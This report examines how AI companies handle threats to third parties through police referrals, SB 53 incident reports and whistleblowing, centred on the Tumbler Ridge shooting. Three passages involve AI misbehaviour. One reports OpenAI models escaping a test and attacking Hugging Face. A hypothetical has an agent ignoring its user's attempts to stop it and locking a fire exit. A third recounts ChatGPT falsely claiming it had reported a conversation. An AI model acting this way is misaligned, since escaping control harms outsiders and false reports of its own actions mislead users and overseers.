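# Incident reporting and whistleblowing at AI companies when safety teams find threats to third parties

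## Three ways a danger can be reported from inside an AI company

Companies that run AI chatbots monitor how people use them, and companies that build AI models test what those models can do. Either activity can reveal a danger to a third party, meaning someone other than the user or the company, such as a co-worker whom a user talks about killing or a business whose network a model has broken into. Such a danger can be reported in three ways. In a referral, the company gives the police information about a user on its own initiative. In an incident report, the company notifies a government body that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, a defined kind of harm. In whistleblowing, an employee personally discloses the danger, either to someone outside the company or through a special channel inside it.

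In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a user who had described gun violence. Its staff debated referring the case to the authorities but decided against it (Fortune, 2026). On 10 February 2026, that user killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Moon (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, that the province had sued the company for failing to notify the authorities.

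### Dangerous users and dangerous models

A user who may hurt someone is usually noticed by the abuse-monitoring team, which looks for people breaking the service's rules. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes that company's process. Automated tools, including blocklists and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), scan what users write and do. They raise a flag when a conversation or account may break the rules or point to harm, and a trained reviewer then reads the conversation in context. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, act against the account, or escalate the case to more senior or more specialised staff. People do this review because software detects worrying language more easily than it judges intent, and a crime novelist can type the same sentence as a man with a grievance.

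The model-testing team is responsible for finding out whether a model may itself cause harm. Testers give the model difficult or tempting tasks under controlled conditions and watch what it does. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, the models hacked the infrastructure around the test, escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face went to its local police before it knew whose models were responsible. Testers usually find this kind of danger, but a victim may find it first.

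Both groups are called the "safety team", which can be misleading. A reviewer whose job is reading threats may know nothing about how a model behaves in tests, and a tester may never see a customer's conversation.

The difference also affects what anyone can do next. A company can withdraw a dangerous model, or at least try to. It has much less control over a dangerous user. It can close the account, but the person remains at large, and the company can no longer see what they are planning. Police, unlike the company, can visit the person. Some cases involve both a dangerous model and a dangerous user. If a model coaches a user through making a nerve agent, both teams have a reason to investigate.

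### Referral to the police

In a referral, the company itself decides whether to report a danger to the police. The test it uses to decide is called a referral threshold. OpenAI, for example, notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". When a company answers a warrant, the police have asked for the information first and a court has authorized the request. After a referral, the police decide whether to visit the person, watch them or do nothing.

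OpenAI maintains that no law required it to make a report in the Tumbler Ridge case. On 7 December 2026, it asked federal courts to dismiss the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports the company's argument that a chatbot company is not in the position of a therapist, who can owe a "special duty to warn" when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. A duty to warn is a legal obligation to alert a likely victim or the police to a danger that someone else poses. The plaintiffs and OpenAI disagree about whether an AI company has this duty.

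Newer chatbot laws do not obviously settle whether a company must report a danger to the police. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that the twelve laws share four themes: disclosure that the user is talking to a machine, safeguards for minors, crisis protocols and false claims of professional licensing. Reporting to the police is not one of them, though a single state's law could still include a rule on it.

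An emergency exception in United States federal privacy law allows a communications provider to give a user's messages to the authorities if the provider believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury. OpenAI considers itself permitted, but not required, to make a referral.

### Incident reports to a government body

Incident reporting comes from fields such as aviation and medicine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes systems that collect reports of harm so that regulators can spot patterns, warn users and write better rules. The designers of such a system must decide which events count, what a report contains, whose reports are mandatory or voluntary, and who can read the results. Reporting is typically mandatory for businesses and voluntary for users and the public. Incident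 reporting is mostly meant to teach people how to prevent similar accidents, whereas a referral tries to stop a particular person before a particular act.

California wrote a system like this into law with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The company first judges whether an event fits the definition, much as it does with a referral. But legislators wrote the definition, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report. New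 York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws with incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

A reporting law's definitions can exclude incidents that people expected it to cover. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the Hugging Face attack below SB 53's reporting threshold. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), the office of a California lawmaker who wants to amend the law says it is unclear whether the attack fell below that threshold. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the public learned of OpenAI's part in the attack because the company disclosed it.

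### Whistleblowing by an employee

In whistleblowing, an individual decides to report the danger, often because the company has decided not to. In 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter calling for a right to warn about advanced AI. The law protects whistleblowers mainly by banning retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion, legal threats or other punishment for a disclosure.

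Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in every industry who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. They may go to a government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. SB 53, a newer California statute, protects reports of danger even where nobody has broken a law, but only if the danger comes from a "catastrophic risk". That means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. This protection covers only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a suitable colleague. Neither statute lists journalists or the person in danger among the recipients.

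Another gap, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by the legal research institute LawAI, is that both statutes protect employees but not contractors. AI companies often hire contractors to test their models for danger.

### Required, permitted and protected

A law requires a disclosure if it penalises people for staying silent. It permits a disclosure if a person may lawfully either speak or stay silent. It protects a disclosure if it penalises someone else, usually an employer, for punishing the speaker. A disclosure can be permitted without being protected. For example, an employee could lawfully phone the police, lose their job for it, and have no claim against the company. A legal requirement also does not guarantee that people will report. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

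| Route | Who decides | Who receives the information | Position in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | The company | The police | Permitted in emergencies under US federal law; the existence of a duty to warn is in dispute |
| Incident report | The company, under a test that legislators wrote | A government body; in California, the Office of Emergency Services | Required for events that fit the definition |
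| Whistleblowing | The individual employee | A manager, an internal channel, a regulator or the police | Protected for some employees, subjects and recipients |

SB 53 puts the duty to report incidents on the developer, not its employees, so a tester who watches a model misbehave and tells nobody outside the company has not breached that duty, even if the company has. Employees do commonly have a duty of confidentiality. OpenAI's reviewers work under confidentiality and data-protection requirements, so a reviewer who sends a conversation to the police without authority may be breaking the terms of the job. SB 53 forbids contracts that would stop a covered employee from making the disclosures it protects, but this does not help someone whose concern falls outside the statute. An employee may still have a moral duty to speak where the law imposes none, but that requires a separate argument.

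### One planned attack, followed through all three routes

Suppose a warehouse worker who has just lost his job tells a chatbot, over several evenings, that he means to shoot his former supervisor and whoever else is on shift. He names the building and asks how to find out when the shifts change, but he gives no date.

A classifier flags a user's conversation, a reviewer escalates it, and investigators assess whether the threat is imminent and credible. If they decide it is, the company tells the police, who find the user at home with a rifle and a map. In this case, the referral works without the other two routes. Incident reporting plays no part because no AI system has caused harm, and no employee has had a reason to take the concern outside the company.

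But the investigators might decide against a referral, because he mentioned no date and much of what he wrote reads like venting. In that case, they ban the account and the police never hear of him. OpenAI describes its criteria as flexible because a user may not spell out the target, means and timing of an attack. Investigators applying flexible criteria can still misjudge a case. A referral can also fail if the police cannot locate the user or do not take the threat seriously.

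SB 53 would almost certainly not catch what the investigators missed. Before the attack there is no incident. If the man then kills six people, the event still has to fit the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four things:

- death or injury that follows from unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- death or injury from loss of control of a model
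- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- a model's deception of its own developer, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

Under the law, catastrophic risk covers a model that gives expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, one that carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and one that evades control. A shooting by a man who had talked to a chatbot fits none of these categories, however many people die. LawAI observes that the law also excludes an attack or murder that a human directs a model to commit, whatever its scale.

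The incident route would apply in a variation of this case where the man has let a frontier model operate his computer to run errands. The model goes beyond anything he asked and continues despite his attempts to stop it. It breaks into the warehouse's door system and locks a fire exit, and a worker breaks an arm in the crush. Because loss of control has caused bodily injury, the company must report the incident to the state within 15 days, even if its abuse-monitoring team has looked at the man, judged him harmless and made no referral.

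In the original example, with the referral refused, the reviewer who escalated the case thinks the investigators are wrong. She can press a manager to reopen it or call the police herself. If either listens in time, whistleblowing has worked after the other two routes failed.

Her legal position is still weak. A court might doubt that screening users for violence makes her a covered employee, a term whose scope LawAI considers ambiguous. Even if she is covered, a shooting by a user is not one of the listed catastrophic risks. Section 1102.5 might help her if the man's messages already amounted to a crime, such as a criminal threat. If she is a contractor, probably neither statute protects her. She may well decide to say nothing, in which case whistleblowing fails even if a second review leads the company to call the police the next day.

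She has stronger legal protection in the case of the locked fire exit. A company that doesn't report that injury has violated SB 53, and the law protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe this and tells the authorities. That protection follows from the company's duty to report, so when the law doesn't require a company to report a dangerous user, its employees lack the simplest legal basis for safely reporting the danger themselves.

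## How a flagged conversation becomes a police referral

A reviewer who thinks the company should have called the police is disagreeing with a decision that involved several people and programs. OpenAI has described the steps in such decisions in more detail than its competitors have.

### Software raises the flag

OpenAI first scans what users type and upload with several kinds of tools. A blocklist catches particular words or phrases. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files, so it can find a photograph that has circulated before but not a newly written threat. Classifiers score text for signs of violence. Reasoning models, language models that work through a problem before answering, can consider more of the context. Nobody reads the conversation at this stage, but people have chosen what the tools look for and how strong a signal must be to raise a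 flag.

Those choices limit what a company can find. OpenAI's investigators once looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They did not yet look for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so a user in crisis could have written for weeks without anyone noticing.

A classifier designed to detect the right danger can still score it too low. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that ChatGPT sometimes produced content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated the content's severity. The same mistake in abuse monitoring would mean that no reviewer saw the conversation. OpenAI also acknowledges that a message may look harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern across several chats, so a tool that scores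 messages one at a time will miss some dangerous users.

A company can catch more real threats by lowering the score at which a conversation is flagged. Its reviewers will then also have to read many more conversations from people who pose no threat, such as novelists, history students and tenants angry at their landlords.

### A reviewer reads the conversation

The reviewer gets the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI asks its reviewers to judge both whether the user has broken its rules and whether the user may commit violence. A teenager who repeatedly asks ChatGPT for bomb recipes out of curiosity has broken the rules but may not be dangerous. A man who writes calmly about his ex-wife's daily routine may pose a threat to her even if he has broken no rule.

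Reviewers have to guess at a user's intent from what the user chose to type. They usually can't find out whether the user owns a gun or has a history of violence, which a police officer could.

The reviewers may also have too much to read. In August 2025, OpenAI described those who handle threats to others as "a small team". Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to search through. OpenAI did not say how many reviewers it has in either of its posts about the process.

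Such a team could quickly fall behind. Suppose, for illustration, that users hold ten million conversations a day, a classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000 of them, and a reviewer needs five minutes to dismiss each false alarm. The 1,000 daily false alarms would take about 83 hours to review, which would fill the working day of ten people before they read any real threats. A backlog is worse here than in most content moderation because a warning that reaches the police after an attack can't prevent it, while leaving an offensive post up for an extra week does only somewhat more harm.

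### Investigators assess the serious cases

When a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI escalates it for deeper investigation, a stage it reserves for a limited subset of cases. Investigators assess the overall risk using structured criteria, which should make two investigators less likely to treat the same conversation differently.

Outsiders do not know the criteria for a referral. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) examined 27 public documents from six American AI companies and found that none had disclosed the specific facts that decide a referral. An investigator at OpenAI presumably knows how much weight a recent gun purchase carries when the user has mentioned no date for an attack, but neither the user nor the person being threatened knows this.

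Mental health and behavioural experts help OpenAI with difficult cases. They might recognise that a user is describing an unwanted thought that frightens them, which a layperson could mistake for a plan, but they are still giving an opinion about someone they have never met. OpenAI's April 2026 post does not specify which role or rank makes the final decision. Staff can also disagree after studying the relevant conversation, as OpenAI's did in June 2025 over the user who later attacked Tumbler Ridge.

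### Dismissal, ban or referral

The company can dismiss the case, ban the user, report the user to the police, or both ban and report them. OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts, and it tries to detect and stop new ones. Users can appeal against a ban, but appealing against a referral is harder because they would first have to know about it. Cheon and colleagues found no company that had disclosed whether it notifies users after a referral.

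In August 2025 OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. But it may notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if its system and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that since July 2026 these parents also get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence.

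In the same update, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously hurting someone, and that it may pause the account of a user who triggers this several times. These measures could interrupt a user's planning, but they could also cut off the conversation just before the user reveals whether the threat is real.

### OpenAI's threshold before and after Tumbler Ridge

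In August 2025, two months after deciding not to refer the Tumbler Ridge user to the police, OpenAI published a policy saying it "may refer" a case to law enforcement if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". By April 2026, two months after the shooting, the company had changed the wording. It now notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not stated a target, means or timing.

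The change of verb matters most. Under the August wording, the company could still choose whether to refer a case to police after its own reviewers had found an imminent threat. In April it gave up that choice, at least on paper. Much of the discretion has probably moved to an earlier step, since investigators still decide which threats count as imminent and credible.

OpenAI broadened the test by dropping the words "serious physical", so any "harm to others" might now qualify, although the rest of the April post is about violence. It also narrowed the test by adding "credible", which gives investigators a reason to set aside an obvious joke.

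The dismissed warehouse worker in the earlier example named a building and asked about shift changes but gave no date. Under the August wording, a reviewer could reasonably have ended the review for lack of a date. Under the April wording, investigators still have to ask whether his interest in the shifts suggests that he means to act soon.

Investigators still have to ask whether an attack is imminent, because OpenAI kept that requirement. It is awkward to apply because the user may not have mentioned a time. Investigators must then infer that an attack is near from other evidence, perhaps a new rifle or a farewell letter.

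Cheon and colleagues propose that companies normally refer a user to police only when the threat is imminent and the target is identifiable, because such referrals are more likely to prevent harm and less likely to rest on speculation. They would allow a narrow exception, which the company must publish in advance, for users who reveal concrete means and preparations. A human would first have to confirm that the user intends to attack and has a realistic chance of doing so. Without this exception, a company could not report someone who had obtained a weapon but had not chosen a date for the attack.

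OpenAI's "flexible" criteria may produce decisions similar to those under Cheon and colleagues' rule, but nobody outside OpenAI can check a particular referral against the April wording. A user or critic could check one against the rule, because Cheon and colleagues say what would justify the flexibility.

OpenAI's privacy policy makes its threshold even less certain. In that policy, which is newer than the April post, the company reserves the right to share information with governments for broader purposes, including protecting rights and property. OpenAI has not said which document takes precedence. Cheon and colleagues' conclusion that OpenAI limits referrals to risks to life or physical safety depends on their assumption that the specific notice about police referrals takes precedence.

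### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, or how many led to arrests or charges. Rijo also noted that OpenAI gave no figure from an earlier quarter for comparison and did not say how many users or conversations the cases came from.

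Without an earlier figure, nobody can tell whether the April threshold led to more referrals. It would be more useful to know how many cases investigators escalated and then decided not to refer. If a company made 200 referrals from 250 escalated cases, it would seem to report almost anything its investigators take seriously, but if it had escalated 20,000 cases, it would seem very selective.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows that in the first half of 2026 the company received 28 emergency requests for user data from governments, along with 146 requests for content and 620 for other data. OpenAI volunteered at least seven times as many cases in three months as governments had raised through emergency requests in the previous six months. The page doesn't list the company's own referrals, but it does list 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the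 American clearing house for child abuse material. US law requires those reports once a company knows of the material, whether or not anyone is in immediate danger.

OpenAI said its referrals were helping disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories as support. One, according to Rijo, was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI gave information about him to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

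A referral may well have protected a child in the Brazilian case, but the case is poor evidence about the third quarter. Counting back 54 days from 13 August puts the arrest around 20 June, so the referral was presumably made before the quarter began and is not among the 200.

The case also shows how many organizations a referral can pass through before it reaches someone who can visit the user in person. The information went from an American company to an American agency, then to a foreign ministry, and each transfer takes time and can lose context. The farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI supplied only what his client typed, not ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him or asked the question he was answering.

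OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. It is supposed to explain how OpenAI detects, investigates and responds to violence, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". As Rijo points out, OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans, and it will decide which findings are meaningful enough to share.

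### Anthropic's two cases

Anthropic's published test is looser than OpenAI's. Under the privacy policy in force since 10 September 2026, the company may share personal data with law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Florida woman arrested after Anthropic reported her Claude chat to police*). These terms don't require the harm to be imminent, and damage to property alone could be enough. Cheon and colleagues found the phrase "imminent physical harm or death" in an exception within Anthropic's policy on government requests, but they did not count it because that policy covers cases where the authorities ask first. In another document, Anthropic reserves the decision to its "sole discretion".

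The company also shares intelligence about organised misuse with authorities "where appropriate", a condition even less specific than those in its privacy policy. The phrase comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams and cyberattacks.

One case partly shows how Anthropic applies its terms. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reconstructs the timing from press reports. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told *The San Francisco Standard*, a local news site, that he had been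 joking. By 4 September the police had not arrested him.

More than three and a half days passed between the messages and the report. Brinsa does not give the time of the flag, so the delay could have occurred in detection, review or the decision to report. If the threat had been real, the user would have had a whole weekend to carry it out. An Anthropic spokesperson nevertheless called the episode "our safeguards process working as intended", perhaps referring more to the outcome than the speed. SB 53's 24-hour deadline for the most urgent incident reports does not cover referrals, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic's published policies do not specify how quickly the company must act on a dangerous user.

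The police also had little information. Boguslaw's critical article in *The American Prospect* points out that Anthropic declined to show officers the messages, citing internal policy. That partly protects the user's privacy, but it leaves the police unable to assess the accusation themselves, because they cannot tell a bad joke from a plan without reading the messages.

The people at risk in the San Francisco case were the company's own staff, so they were not strictly third parties. A company has more reason to report a threat against itself, and often knows more about it. According to Boguslaw, Anthropic told *The Wall Street Journal* that it tracks worrying behaviour through a "person-of-interest process", and its security staff were already tracking several people involved in incidents that it reported to police. A stranger whom a user threatens in a chat is unlikely to have security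 staff tracking that user.

The Florida case is a better guide to how Anthropic treats threats against outsiders. At 5:10 a.m. on Saturday 26 September, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs threatened in a chat with Claude to "shoot up" the Lee County sheriff's office. About 20 hours later, early on Sunday, she sent a message about having a new gun. According to Constantin, who draws on the arrest report, Anthropic's monitoring picked up the messages because it looks for key phrases and potentially threatening content. They were severe enough to go to a human review team, which reported them to law enforcement, and deputies arrested the woman at her home.

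Constantin does not say when Anthropic reported to the police. The report must have come within about four days of the first message, because a local news outlet had reported the arrest by 30 September. Court records list a felony charge filed the same day under a Florida law on written threats of mass shootings and terrorism.

The woman later said that she uses AI like a diary, but reviewers may not have been able to tell. She had named a target, claimed to have a weapon and written about both within a day, which meets nearly every criterion a referral threshold could include. If she was venting, those facts would have misled even a careful reviewer.

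### Rules at the other companies

Cheon and colleagues give the broadest review of what companies publish. Three of them separately judged each company's documents against criteria such as severity, imminence and human review. They agreed on 41 of 48 final judgments and settled the rest by majority. They were unanimous on imminence and on how a company reaches its decision, but disagreed more about the severity of harm. The table lists the main terms they found.

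| Company | When it may volunteer information | How it reaches the decision | Recipient it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Trained staff review the case in context | Police |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its employees or its customers | The company's belief; no human review mentioned | Police |
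| Meta | Seven situations, including emergencies, fraud prevention and protecting property | Good-faith belief; human review possible but not tied to referral | Police and other bodies |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to a person or to property | Good-faith belief | Police and government |
| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | Good-faith belief; human review possible but not tied to referral | None |
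| xAI | Protecting rights, property or personal safety | Not stated | None |

Google and xAI have no published rule about reporting a dangerous user to the police. Their general clauses on disclosing information to outsiders are broad enough to cover a referral. xAI, for example, may disclose what users write in order to protect the safety of "any person". Both companies may still make referrals, but without a published rule, their users cannot predict when.

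Microsoft's terms are more specific but still give it broad discretion. On a question-and-answer page, the company says it may report "limited information" if someone commits a crime against it or its customers, even if nobody is in physical danger. Its general privacy terms are broader and cover personal content such as emails and stored files. Meta mentions imminent bodily harm, but only as an example within one of its seven situations, so it could also report a user over suspected fraud.

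None of the six companies requires an identifiable target. Only OpenAI states that humans decide whether to refer. Anthropic evidently used human reviewers in Florida, so a company may take more care than it promises in its published terms, and presumably it could also take less. Studies of published documents cannot detect such differences between terms and practice.

Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno took a similar approach in *AI Accomplices?*, a paper published on 23 November 2026 by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. According to Brinsa, they examined what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta say on their websites about violent content. The paper therefore includes a Chinese company, while Cheon and colleagues looked only at American ones. Brinsa's own complaint is that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do but not who does it, what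 threshold applies, or what happens to conversations that reviewers decide not to report.

Companies may soon face more pressure to answer such questions. ABC News reported on 3 December 2026 that a coalition of state and local prosecutors was urging AI companies to do more to stop people from planning shootings with their products (*Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*).

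### When a chatbot claims to have filed a report

A user may wrongly believe that a conversation has entered this process because the chatbot said so. In 2025, Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, analysed a long exchange in which ChatGPT had drawn a man named Brooks into a delusion. ChatGPT told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI, but the company confirmed that it had not.

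Chatbots produce text that fits the conversation, and "I have escalated this" fits well when a distressed user asks for help. The tools that raise flags run separately from the model's replies. ChatGPT could not send the report it described, but it repeatedly stated that it had. Adler told *Fortune*, in remarks quoted by Winsome Marketing, that the messages were "so convincing and so adamant" that he wondered whether OpenAI had added the ability since he left.

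OpenAI's real monitoring might have helped. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, it is unclear whether the company was running safety classifiers on ChatGPT conversations at the time, but such classifiers would probably have flagged this one.

A chatbot's false claim that it has alerted the authorities would be more dangerous if the conversation were about hurting somebody else. Suppose a woman finds her brother's threats on a shared computer, with the chatbot's claim below them. She might reasonably decide that she doesn't need to call the police herself.

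## What OpenAI saw, decided and changed in the Tumbler Ridge case

Eight months before the Tumbler Ridge attack, the case reached the last step of OpenAI's process, where the company chooses between banning a user and referring them to the police. In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a 17-year-old in British Columbia, spent several days describing gun violence to ChatGPT. Software flagged her account, employees read what she had written, and the company banned her without telling the police. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and a teaching assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

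Accounts of the June decision come from OpenAI, from unnamed employees who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*, and from the survivors, families and provincial government now suing the company. OpenAI has reason to present the decision as careful, and the plaintiffs to present it as cynical.

### The flag and the debate in June 2025

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's artificial intelligence minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February 2026. After an automated system detected the account, human reviewers found that the user had broken OpenAI's rules, and the company closed the account. The reviewers did not refer her to the police because they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the referral threshold required.

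The *Journal* reported an internal debate that O'Leary left out. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, according to The Decoder's summary of the story, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some of them saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it.

Michigan Public (2026) reported on a complaint filed in April for a 12-year-old girl whom the shooter gravely injured. Her lawyers allege that the safety team that monitors for abuse reviewed the content and urged management to notify the authorities, but that management refused.

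| | OpenAI's account | Press reports from unnamed employees | Plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the flag | "Furtherance of violent activities" | Gun violence scenarios over several days | "Gun violence activity and planning" |
| Who considered a referral | Human reviewers | About a dozen employees, some of whom urged senior managers to call the police | A safety team that urged a report, and executives who reviewed the flag |
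| Why the company made no referral | No credible and imminent planning | Senior managers decided against it | Leaders feared a precedent and damage to the company's reputation |

The two descriptions of the flag differ over the word "planning". AP's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports OpenAI's wording. If the plaintiffs are quoting the name of a category in OpenAI's software, the name shows what kind of danger the software was meant to detect, not that anyone found a plan.

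OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral, but it is less clear how strongly its staff wanted one. The plaintiffs say a team gave a warning and its leaders overruled it, but the *Journal* reported that only some of the dozen staff wanted to call the police. Senior managers who hear a divided group are in a different position from managers who reject a unanimous recommendation, and a court may eventually have to decide which happened.

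### What the company and the police each knew

Much of the evidence that makes the danger look obvious now did not exist in June 2025. American prosecutors, who charged a man in October 2026 with conspiring in the attack, allege that in January 2026 the attacker raised with him the idea of targeting her former school instead of a shopping mall. Most of the weapons questions that the plaintiffs cite also appear to date from after the ban. But reviewers did have several days of violent scenarios, and there was earlier material they could have looked for. Johnson (2026), in *‘Barbie with a body count’*, reported that the lawsuit includes a spring 2025 conversation in which she told ChatGPT about violent thoughts.

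The managers were right about imminence only in a narrow sense, since the attack was eight months away. Credibility is harder to judge from outside. A person can be serious about violence long before she is ready to act, and a threshold that requires both credibility and imminence will miss her during that time. The employees who wanted to call the police may have given more weight to how serious she seemed than to how soon she might act.

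After the attack, OpenAI publicly gave two general reasons for being careful about referrals. O'Leary cited the privacy of the vast majority of people, who use ChatGPT responsibly. The company also told *The Globe and Mail* that too many referrals could distress young people, a statement that Edelson, a law firm for the plaintiffs, quotes on its page *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Both concerns are reasonable. An officer at the door could badly frighten a troubled teenager who was only writing fiction. But these may not be the reasons that persuaded OpenAI's managers in June.

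Seven families allege that OpenAI's managers refused to alert the police because doing so would "set a precedent" for contacting them whenever its security team identified a user planning violence, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. They add that such reports would have shown the public how often the company's staff considered its users dangerous. OpenAI could also have had a better reason to fear a precedent, because a company that reports every alarming conversation will send police to many harmless people. The families have not yet proved what the managers were thinking.

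The police had information that OpenAI lacked. NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) reports that officers had visited the family's home several times over the teenager's mental health and had temporarily removed guns. Their last visit was in spring 2025, weeks or months before the flag. A local officer could have read her messages in light of that history, but to an OpenAI reviewer she was one of many users writing about shootings.

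Even without an arrest, a referral might have helped keep the guns in police custody. Police returned them after their lawful owner asked for them back. A relative told *The Globe and Mail* that this happened about a month before the attack. If so, police were probably still holding the guns when OpenAI made its decision, and a referral on file could have given them a reason to oppose the return. That might not have prevented the shooting. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), who police the area, said in February 2026 that they had never seized the main weapon used at the school, although a court filing reported in November claims that they had returned a gun used in the attack.

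Roblox, a gaming platform, may also have had a warning sign. The Decoder notes that the shooter had allegedly used it to simulate a mass shooting in a mall. Neither company could easily have connected these signs to the family's history with the police, but the police could have if the companies had reported them.

### The second account

After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account on the same device, according to court documents that NPR read. OpenAI already had a system for detecting banned users who return, but O'Leary acknowledged that the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. It then passed the account to the police.

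This failure is separate from the decision not to refer her to the police, and in some ways it is harder to defend. In June, reviewers had to judge an uncertain threat from a user they had only just noticed. If OpenAI had recognised her when she came back, reviewers could have considered both accounts together. Someone who returns after a ban for violent content and keeps asking about weapons gives a company more reason to call the police than she did the first time.

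The plaintiffs quote an exchange about the ban in which ChatGPT told her that, since nobody had contacted her, OpenAI was almost certainly enforcing its terms of service and had not gone to the police. This was correct, although ChatGPT had no evident access to that information. The ban had made her aware of OpenAI's concern without alerting anyone who could visit her.

### From the attack to the disclosure

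OpenAI and the RCMP have both confirmed that the company contacted the police after the attack. British Columbia's government objects to what happened just before that contact. On 23 February, CJME published a timeline of the government's dealings with OpenAI that the premier, David Eby, had given reporters.

By coincidence, OpenAI had arranged meetings with British Columbia officials about possibly opening an office in the province. On 10 February its representatives met Rick Glumac, the minister of state for artificial intelligence, at about 1:30 p.m., shortly before police announced an active shooter. The next day they met Meghan Sali, Eby's principal secretary, a couple of hours after police named Van Rootselaar. Eby said that OpenAI mentioned no concerning information at either meeting. On 12 February, the company asked Sali how to contact the RCMP.

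OpenAI's silence on 10 February is easy to explain, since it had no reason yet to connect an old account with a shooting that the police had not announced. The meeting on 11 February is more troubling, but it doesn't prove that anyone concealed anything. The people sent to discuss an office may not have known about an account that a different team had banned eight months earlier, and finding it could easily have taken more than two hours. Eby later said that OpenAI "did come forward" and had not tried to cover up the matter, although he called its failure to tell police before the killings a "colossal, horrific mistake" (CJDC-TV's *Eby credits OpenAI for coming clean after mass killings in Tumbler Ridge*).

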